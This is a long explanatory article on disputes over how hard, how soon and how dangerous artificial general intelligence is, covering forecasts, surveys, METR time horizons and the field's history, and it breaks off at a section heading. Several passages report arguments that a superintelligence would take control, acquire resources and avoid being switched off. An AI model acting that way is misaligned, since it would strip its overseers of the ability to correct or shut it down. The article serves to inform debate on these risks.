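# Competing accounts of how hard, how fast and how dangerous the path to artificial general intelligence is

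## The questions in dispute and the meanings of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. The subject is topical because of large language models, which are neural networks that companies train on enormous amounts of text and then train further to answer questions, write software and do other work on a computer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind both say AGI is their goal. Researchers, investors and officials disagree about whether such models will reach it, when, and what would happen next.

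These views usually come as part of an account, or narrative, which is a story, true or false, about where AI is heading that links facts and causes to a lesson about what to do. The superintelligence view is that self-improving AI, superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best people at virtually every cognitive task) and rapid transformation are all likely within years. The normal-technology view, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in 2025, is that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. The race framing presents AGI as a contest between states or firms that one side must win. Each account answers several questions at once, and a person can accept one answer without accepting the rest.

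### Five questions

One dispute is about how hard AGI is to build. Companies have made much of their progress by scaling, which means using more computing power, data and training. Some people expect scaling, with refinements, to be enough, and think the remaining obstacles are mostly engineering and money. Others think the design of current models lacks something that no amount of computing power will supply.

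One dispute is over how soon AGI will come. Forecasters answer with a timeline, a date for a stated milestone. This is usually the median, the year by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. Some timelines come from superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Others extrapolate a trend such as the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate (usually 50%). People who think AGI will be hard to build do not always think it is far away. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 66% thought AGI already existed or would exist within five years, while 52.4% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to more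 than 100%, so at least 19 of the 103 gave both answers, though the sample is too small to generalise from.

Another question is how fast AI would progress after reaching roughly human level. The period from then until superintelligence is called the takeoff, and a fast takeoff is a short one. People who expect a fast takeoff usually rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which are then better at that research. If this loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating, the result is called an intelligence explosion. There would be time to pass laws and retrain people during a takeoff of ten years, but not during one of six months.

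One disputed question is how hard it is to make AGI safe through alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The word "hard" causes confusion here, because someone who says that AGI is hard may mean that it is hard to build, which should reassure people who fear it, or that it is hard to survive. If building AGI is easy and alignment is hard, AGI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it. If building it takes decades, safety researchers in principle have decades too, but it is difficult to work out how to control a system when nobody knows what it will look like.

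How quickly society changes depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use across firms and institutions. A model might manage most of an accountant's tasks years before accounting firms, insurers and courts are willing to rely on it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the AI company Anthropic, suggests that the public already separates what AI can do from what it will change. It reports that 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Part of that difference is reasonable, since a roofer can believe AI will make discoveries and still expect to be roofing in 2030. Among Anthropic's own staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of such a discovery by 2030, and over half expected it to be able to do that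 much of their own work.

### Five people, five sets of answers

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because they learn mostly from text and have a poor grasp of the physical world. He expects human-level AI to arrive gradually and to pursue the goals its designers give it, and he dismisses warnings that it could cause human extinction.

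Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, agrees about language models. He argued in a Royal Society lecture, described by R&D World, that scaling is an empirical trend like Moore's law, the repeated doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and that Moore's law ran out. He prefers hybrid systems with specialised parts and doubts that AGI is the right goal for now. But he is concerned about existing AI and has campaigned for regulation, including before the US Senate in 2023, whereas LeCun has opposed regulating research and development.

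Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with his colleague Nate Soares. A Bloomberg article, which Insider.gr published in Greek, treats the book as the most extreme form of the experts' warnings. The book argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone. This argument does not depend on when superintelligence arrives. If LeCun is right and language models stall, the argument about what happens once somebody finds a better method must still be judged on its own premises.

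Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that very capable AI is close and could go badly, but his company is building it anyway. Insider.gr reports that in September 2026 he called for slower development and for independent third parties to evaluate the models. That position makes sense for someone who thinks safety is difficult but achievable with more time, though not for Yudkowsky, who wants development stopped.

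Narayanan can accept that models will keep improving, but he and Kapoor expect firms and institutions to adopt new abilities slowly. They also doubt that AGI is a useful milestone, because little would change on the day a laboratory declared it. Narayanan and LeCun have different reasons for expecting a wait, though they can sound alike in a newspaper. A laboratory breakthrough next year would remove LeCun's reason but not Narayanan's.

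### What a single scale hides

Commentators nevertheless like to place such people on one line from sceptic to believer. *The Three AI Pills*, a summer 2026 essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, offers a careful version, in which taking a pill means taking a proposition seriously. The "AI pill" is that AI exists and can do what it already does. The "AGI pill" is that it will be able to do a lot more. The "ASI pill" (artificial superintelligence) is that it will do nearly everything better than you, within our natural lifetimes.

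People can take none, one, two or three, and Mowshowitz, who has taken all three, considers only taking two or three reasonable. Those who have taken none remember ChatGPT's old failures and have never seen a coding agent. Those who stop at one, among whom he counts most economists and most people in government, judge AI by what it can do today. Those who stop at two expect AI to do most digital work and speed up economic growth, but expect daily life to stay recognisable, much as life in 1926 resembles life now.

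His premise is that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about future capabilities. Research by Sacher and colleagues gives this some support. They found that people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and that the link is very similar among US workers and Anthropic staff. The two groups differ much more over what AI will be able to do than over how that would affect jobs.

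But counting pills leaves out a lot. LeCun has often said that machines will one day surpass people in every domain. If he expects that within a lifetime, he has taken all three pills, as Yudkowsky has, though the two agree on almost nothing relevant to policy. The count also has no clear place for someone like Narayanan, who can accept that capabilities are rising and still expect slow change. The third pill combines a claim about AI's ability with claims about its consequences: that AI takes your job and then the next one, that it figures out nearly everything remarkably quickly, and that people who rely on it less lose out to people who rely on it more. Each of those consequences could fail to follow even if the claim about ability were true.

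The scale does not measure danger. Mowshowitz adds danger as a separate premise when he says that people who have taken the third pill and are also realistic about the state of alignment will want to go further than current proposals. He also thinks the second pill is enough to justify nearly every measure under serious discussion, such as safety testing, audits, transparency rules and more alignment research. If he is right, legislators can adopt most of these measures without settling whether superintelligence is coming, and the dispute over the third pill matters mainly to those who want a full international pause.

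### How the wording moves the date

Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' forecasts of future events, runs two questions whose answers many people quote as forecasts of "AGI". *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires one unified system that can pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges converse with the machine and with people and try to tell which is which. The same system must also resolve at least 90% of a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, match a good school-leaver on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn to explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

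The harder question is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to expose it as a machine and may use images and audio as well as text. It must also do well on exams across many subjects, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and assemble a detailed model car from instructions when given a suitable robot body. Traders bet on the same criteria in a Manifold market of the same name.

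In August 2025 the median Metaculus forecast was April 2027 for the weaker milestone and July 2032 for the stronger one. On 26 July 2026 the site listed August 2028 and October 2032. The year in a claim that "Metaculus expects AGI" by some date can therefore shift by four or five years depending on which question is used, and the model car requirement probably accounts for a fair part of that gap. The spread within one definition is larger still. In August 2025 the middle half of the forecast for the stronger milestone ran from November 2027 to December 2041.

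Surveys of AI researchers have produced strangely different forecasts depending on whether they ask about tasks or occupations. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked people who publish at the main AI conferences when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks when "full automation of labour" will be feasible, meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the aggregate forecast from the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance that full automation of labour would be feasible by 2116.

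That makes little sense if occupations consist of tasks, because machines that can do all the tasks can do all the jobs, or very nearly all. The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it is not peculiar to one sample. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for it, though they point to differences in how the questionnaire led up to each question. Only the version about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents to the other version had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking of such a job may well have led them to give a later date. Slow adoption should not explain the gap, because the question told respondents to consider only feasibility,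 but some may have considered adoption anyway.

The form of the question affects forecasts even when the milestone stays the same. Some respondents estimated the number of years until machines would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of doing every task. Others estimated the probability that machines would do so within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% point was 17 years with the first form and 34 with the second.

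The gap narrowed in the newest round of the survey but is still 56 years. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports medians of 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws. But a better sample would not settle whether 2042 or 2098 is the date that experts give for AGI, since the same survey can be cited for either.

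Some forecasters have responded by replacing AGI with a narrower target. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI that codes well enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition is much clearer than "most cognitive tasks", but applying it still requires guessing what a company would choose if forced to.

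### The claims of 2026 that AGI has arrived

Several prominent people announced in 2026 that AGI was already here. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, did so twice (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*). He first did so in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, using a modest definition of AGI as an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, according to R&D World. By this definition, AGI can exist even if no machine can build a large company. Huang declared again in September that AGI had arrived, after OpenAI had released its model GPT-6 Astra (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

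In an interview covered by TechRadar's *'We crossed that about 3 months ago'*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen relied on his own experience, saying that 99% of the time the AI's answer is better than the one he would get from almost any expert he could ask. He may be right, but he is comparing only answers, and doctors and lawyers do much besides answer questions.

OpenAI's case is harder to judge because the company has its own, stricter definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Earlier in the year its president, Greg Brockman, put himself at "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years in a "jagged" form, meaning that it could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer but would still be uneven. When Astra came out on 3 September, OpenAI said the release marked the beginning of the "AGI era",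 as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reports. Brockman suggested that people might one day look back on this period as when AGI was created, according to Daily Pakistan's *'GPT Astra brings AI to Human Intelligence' as Nvidia Chief drops bombshell*.

An "era" is vaguer than "most economically valuable work", the standard in OpenAI's definition. Test scores cannot show that a system has met that definition, because it covers work across the whole economy, much of it physical. Brockman's own description covers only what people do at a computer. The verdict on a system with jagged abilities also depends on the wording of the standard. A system that is superhuman at code but poor at some simple chores can qualify as AGI if the standard is "most" cognitive tasks, but not if it is "all". The usual definition uses "most or all", so it allows either verdict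 on the same model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has himself called AGI a poorly defined term.

In the summer Altman and Elon Musk had gone further and said that the singularity had arrived. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* defines it as the point at which people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself. This is a claim about takeoff, separate from any claim about AGI. Huang, for example, thinks AGI is here but dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) contrasts Altman's version with the 1993 essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge that popularised the idea. Altman's is milder. He expects AI to speed up scientific research and help create better AI, which is far short of an abrupt break in history.

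Marcus replied that none of the executives had said what they meant, so he considered several possible meanings. He argued that there is no age of abundance, that technological growth has not escaped human control, and that people could still switch the systems off if they wanted to. He added that employers who boast of replacing staff with AI keep quietly rehiring humans. His examples are fair objections to the grander readings, but not to Altman's milder one, which requires only that AI speeds up research.

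The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less sure that anyone could tell. He said the singularity might be like falling into a black hole, where a person passes the point of no return without noticing anything. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but he also said that current systems do not go on learning from experience, so that using one is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". This objection is more useful than most because it identifies an ability that Andreessen's test of answers would never detect and that almost any definition based on whole jobs would require.

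The Cybernews poll suggests that researchers would disagree about AGI even if they used the same definition. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. Given this definition, 22.3% of the researchers said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

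## Where the rival accounts came from, 1950 to 2022

The main positions on AGI are decades older than language models. People had stated most of them by 1965, when the best programs played checkers well. They argued from what a machine might one day be because they had little other evidence. Some of their arguments apply to any machine design, but others concerned the methods of the day and became much weaker when those methods changed.

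### The danger argument from Turing to Bostrom

The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in the nineteenth century that machines might come to rule people. Alan Turing, the mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, gave a reason to take this seriously in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He described how computers might learn and improve, and thought that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI risk, quotes Turing's conclusion that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control.

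Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also worried that machines could be dangerous without being cleverer than people. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, pointed to checkers programs that learned from past games and could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. If a machine acts faster than people can follow, they may not know they should turn it off until it is too late. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally, and wanted people to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Researchers now call the challenge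 of ensuring this the alignment problem.

Wiener did less well as a forecaster. *How effectively can we plan for future decades* (2013), from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls Wiener's medium-term worries about automation naive in retrospect and suggests that better reasoning would have improved on them even at the time. This is fairly damning, since MIRI shares his concern about purposes. But the bottle factory argument does not rest on his predictions about automation.

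The argument for runaway progress came from I. J. Good, a statitician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. His definition leaves open whether each new machine would improve on the last by enough to keep the process going, a question later formal models address.

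Good nevertheless opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also repeatedly predicted when one would arrive. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 he had moved to about 1994, give or take ten years, according to Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down old AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy and read them in context.

Vernor Vinge took up the idea in 1993 and was gloomier. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the human era to end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 is still ahead.

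Yudkowsky, who was influenced by Vinge, founded the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. Within a few years he had decided that a superintelligence would not be benevolent unless somebody worked out how to make it so. The institute later dismissed the idea of resentful robots as science fiction and argued that the danger was indifference, because an AI might use the scarce resources people need to live for something else.

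Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave these arguments their most systematic form in *Superintelligence* (2014), published when AI systems could barely guide a robot to open a door. He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and that a superintelligence would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off whatever its goal. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reports that Elon Musk and Bill Gates both recommended the book, while many prominent AI researchers thought Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction from nearer problems.

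### Early forecasts of human-level machines

John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon gave the field of artificial intelligence its name in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and expected one summer's work to produce a significant advance on at least one of their problems. The proposal gives no date for human-level AI. Fifty years later, McCarthy said the workshop had disappointed him because AI was harder than the organisers had thought.

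Others did give dates. Herbert Simon, another pioneer of the field, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would compose music that critics accepted as having aesthetic value. A computer did not beat the reigning chess champion in a match until 1997. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing any work that a man can do, which may be the most quoted failed prediction in AI. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting AGI, because in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. That context changes what Simon was forecasting about employment, but it is a weaker defense of his claim about what machines would be technically able to do.

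Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Critics often quote a more extreme prediction from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which he supposedly said a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky vehemently denied saying it. The article also called Turing "Ronald" and described Shakey, a robot that could barely negotiate a straight corridor, as nearly ready to explore the moon. The 1967 prediction is better evidence that Minsky was wrong, because it appears in his own book.

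Early researchers were optimistic partly because many of them believed that great chess required the same principles as all other intelligent behaviour, so a program that mastered chess would have solved the problem of general intelligence. Some also assumed that they would learn how the human mind works within a few years.

After the early 1970s, forecasts of this kind became rare. Muehlhauser reports that a search for forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992 found only three, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. All three projected the growth in computing power forward until it matched an estimate of the brain's. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the method famous in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and has consistently predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029.

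Such forecasts assume that sufficient hardware is the main thing missing. If AGI also needs an idea that nobody has had, it may not arrive even when computers match the brain.

### Dreyfus and the limits of symbolic AI

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher teaching at MIT, wrote "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" for the RAND Corporation in 1965 and expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He criticized symbolic AI, in which programmers represent facts as symbols and write rules for manipulating them. He noticed that researchers succeeded quickly on simple problems and then stalled on harder ones, and thought they were wrong to treat the first successes as steps towards general intelligence.

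Dreyfus's explanation was that people do not think by following rules like these. A good chess player sees that one side of the board looks weak before counting out any moves, and a listener takes an ambiguous word in the sense that fits the conversation without running through the alternatives. Programmers who wanted to capture this in rules would need further rules for deciding which facts mattered in each situation, and then more rules for applying those. Dreyfus thought the need for more rules would never end, because the background knowledge people rely on is mostly skill rather than a set of facts.

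Muehlhauser at first expected little from Dreyfus, a critic who had written his dissertation on Heidegger. After reading Dreyfus's 1965 paper, he concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the AI of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes Dreyfus as one of its five case studies, and Muehlhauser counts it among the assessments that found him right on many points. The methods of the 1960s did fail outside carefully simplified problems, and machine translation went badly partly because programs did not understand the sentences.

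Chess is a difficult case for Dreyfus. He mocked the chess programs of his day and then lost to one in 1967, and the computer that beat the world champion thirty years later relied mainly on searching enormous numbers of positions. He may have been right about how people play, but a machine did not have to play the same way to win.

Neural networks weakened Dreyfus's argument much more. Nobody writes the rules for a neural network. Instead, training adjusts the strengths of its connections until it gives good answers to many examples. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with symbolic methods, but neural networks also run on digital computers. After 2012, when a network from the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, programs began to do well at the kind of perception and pattern-matching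 that he had thought rules could never capture. In a 1992 edition of his book, he accepted that his main objection did not apply to networks, but he doubted that one would generalise as people do unless it had a human-like body and needs.

Shannon anticipated some of this in a 1961 panel discussion, when he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might require a machine in which groups of components did the work and no single component had a simple function. But he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells within the next decade or two without a breakthrough in the study of the brain.

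Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, raised doubts from inside the field. In "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990), he argued that evolution had taken most of its time to produce perception and movement, so these were probably the hard part, and reasoning and language would be fairly simple to add afterward. He built robots that linked sensing directly to action, without a central model of the world. Moravec had made a similar observation about what is hard for machines, yet he expected human-level robots within decades. Language models have since acquired language and a good deal of reasoning ability without a body, which counts against the order Brooks proposed. His later warning against inferring general competence from performance on a single task has held up better.

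### The AI winters

An AI winter is a period when funding and interest collapse after the field fails to produce what it promised. In 1966 an American advisory committee found no prospect of useful machine translation of general scientific text, and the government cancelled its translation projects. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI had fallen well short of its promises, largely because the number of possibilities a program must consider grows extremely fast as problems become more realistic. Britain then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities, and the US military's research agency cut its AI funding at about the same time.

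Historians disagree about how severe the AI downturn of the 1970s was. One of them, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, describes roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes" because the promise of applications kept money flowing. By the early 1980s companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow job. One that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in a 1984 panel discussion to warn colleagues who were promising too much. The downturn they feared came a few years later, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed and customers found expert systems expensive to maintain.

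Muehlhauser argues that the boom of the 1980s was mostly about useful narrow products, so its end is rather weak evidence about AGI, though people often cite the two winters together as proof that AGI forecasts fail. Loss of funding is also poor evidence that a method cannot work. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks have certain limits, and funding for neural networks then fell to almost nothing. Those limits applied to simple versions, and larger networks with more layers are now the basis of every current language model.

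### AGI as a name and as a company's goal

By 2000 few AI researchers talked about human-level machines. Ben Goertzel, who still wanted to build one, needed a title for a collection of essays by people who shared that goal, and his former colleague Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 paper on military technology, but Goertzel and Legg spread it. The book came out in 2007. At the first AGI conference, in 2008, the researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems of almost any design would tend towards potentially dangerous behaviour.

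Researchers who adopted the name AGI expected results sooner than other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that, among people who made public predictions from 2000 onwards, the median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The gap probably reflects who chose to work on AGI, since people who thought it was a century away had good reason to work on something else.

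Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. A year later, Legg told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century. He and Hassabis had used a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute to approach Peter Thiel, who became an early investor. Google bought the company in 2014, which alarmed Musk because he did not trust Google with the technology.

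Sam Altman wrote early in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Elon Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December. Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, arguing that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models and that a careful company should be among those building them.

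The danger of AGI thus became a reason to build it. This reasoning holds only if AGI would be built anyway and the new laboratory does not bring it much closer. The second condition is the doubtful one, because OpenAI became a serious rival to Google, and Anthropic to OpenAI. Yudkowsky, whose warnings had helped create the concern, thought launching OpenAI had badly damaged humanity's chances of survival.

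### What failed predictions show

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to measure how good predictions of AGI had been. They used a collection of 257 published predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range and the date with a 50% chance if it gave probabilities. He also sorted the predictors into experts and non-experts.

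Gaps of fifty years between expert predictions were quite common. The most common prediction was that AI was 16 to 25 years away, which accounted for 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 from non-experts (39%). Good's guesses in 1962 and 1970, of 16 and 24 years, both fall in this range. A cynical explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the predictor's work important but too far away for anyone to check it during the predictor's career. Armstrong and Sotala call the clustering only weak evidence of a preference for that range. They put more weight on how closely expert predictions resembled those of non-experts, and on the lack of feedback, since people rarely become good at a kind of judgement if they never find out whether they were right.

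Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people predict exciting technologies will arrive just before their own deaths. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* named it in 2007 after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* recounts that Maes had plotted the dates by which people predicted minds would be uploaded into computers against the years in which those people would turn seventy. The two reportedly matched, but nobody kept the data. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of their predictions, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between people's ages and how long they predicted the wait would be. The law may still hold for uploading, which would save the predictor's life more directly than AGI would.

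Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging claim was that recent predictions looked just like the 15 that had already failed. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows that this comparison is biased. If one person in 1990 predicted AI within 20 years and another within 50, only the first prediction could have failed by 2012, so a list of failures contains too many short predictions whatever people believed at the time. AI Impacts also made a fairer comparison, between predictions from before and after 2000, and found that they were distributed similarly. This is some evidence that people were not learning much from events, though most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another.

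AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and entries that were not about general AI from the sample of 95 predictions and added a few that were missing, which left 65. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of those came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The predictions are therefore hardly independent. People who volunteer predictions also expect AGI roughly a decade sooner than people who answer surveys. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years and 32% in 20 to 50 years, but the largest group, 42%, thought it would take more than 50, which meant after 2022. The experts of the time did not all expect AGI soon.

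Old failures also can't show that a new prediction is false. Good was wrong about 1978, but AGI could still arrive in 2030. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds that it is hard to learn much from old long-range forecasts of any kind, because they were often too vague to check, seldom stated how confident the forecaster was, and usually had no baseline for comparison. The record does justify giving little weight to a date that rests only on an expert's feeling, and allowing for much more uncertainty than most forecasters admit. This applies equally to an expert who feels sure that AGI is a century away.

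It applies less to forecasters who extend a measured trend, because they can find out within months whether the trend is holding. But Moravec and Kurzweil also extended a measured trend, the growth of computing power, and it did continue. Their weak point was the step from computing power to human-level intelligence, and a modern forecaster has to defend a similar step.

Muehlhauser thinks he might have been swept up in the excitement of the early 1960s if he had studied the field for fewer than 15 hours and talked mainly to optimists like Simon and Minsky. He thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon if he had studied it for more than 40 hours. He concedes that this is a guess made with hindsight. Shannon and Dreyfus based their doubts on what the programs of the time could do, when there was hardly any record of failed predictions.

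## The argument that AGI is near because measured trends continue

Moravec and Kurzweil could chart only the growth of hardware. Forecasters can now also chart what AI models can do, and many conclude from these charts that AGI is a few years off. Models have become steadily more capable as companies used more computing power and found better methods. These forecasters assume that companies will keep doing both for some years, and that the tests behind the charts measure the abilities that matter. If they are right, the trend would reach general human-level ability fairly soon at its current pace.

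This argument requires no theory of intelligence, and it has held up despite some confident predictions that progress was about to stall. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the current, faster trend on one index began in early 2024, when people were saying that training larger models had stopped producing worthwhile gains.

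### Aschenbrenner's factors of ten

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, gave the argument its best-known form in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He counted progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power behind the leading models was growing about threefold a year, which is half an order of magnitude. Better algorithms were contributing about as much again by getting the same results from less computing power. Together they made what he called effective compute grow about tenfold a year. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it time to reason before it answers or a computer to work with.

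Aschenbrenner compared OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. He expected another jump of about that size by the end of 2027, which would produce a model able to do the work of an AI researcher. To believe this, he wrote, people only had to believe in "straight lines on a graph". But the lines tracked effective compute and didn't show how much of it a model would need to do a researcher's work, which he inferred from the comparison with schoolchildren.

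His deadline is still a year away. He was right about unhobbling, since models that reason at length and agents that operate a computer have produced much of the progress since 2024. The artificial researcher does not exist yet, though it looks less far-fetched than it did. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic asked 18 of its researchers about its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it, according to Todd. None had thought this possible with the model Anthropic released two months earlier. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the question further with the researchers.

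### How METR measures a time horizon

Most people who make the argument now cite a chart from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. The chart shows time horizons, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. For some tasks it has no reliable times and relies on estimates. It then gives a model six attempts at every task and fits a curve to the results:

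p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), so the two horizons are far apart when the curve is shallow.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task, and models usually finish several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, so its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, it looked at the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

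*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists how models' horizons have grown. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

### Benchmarks that run out, and Epoch's index

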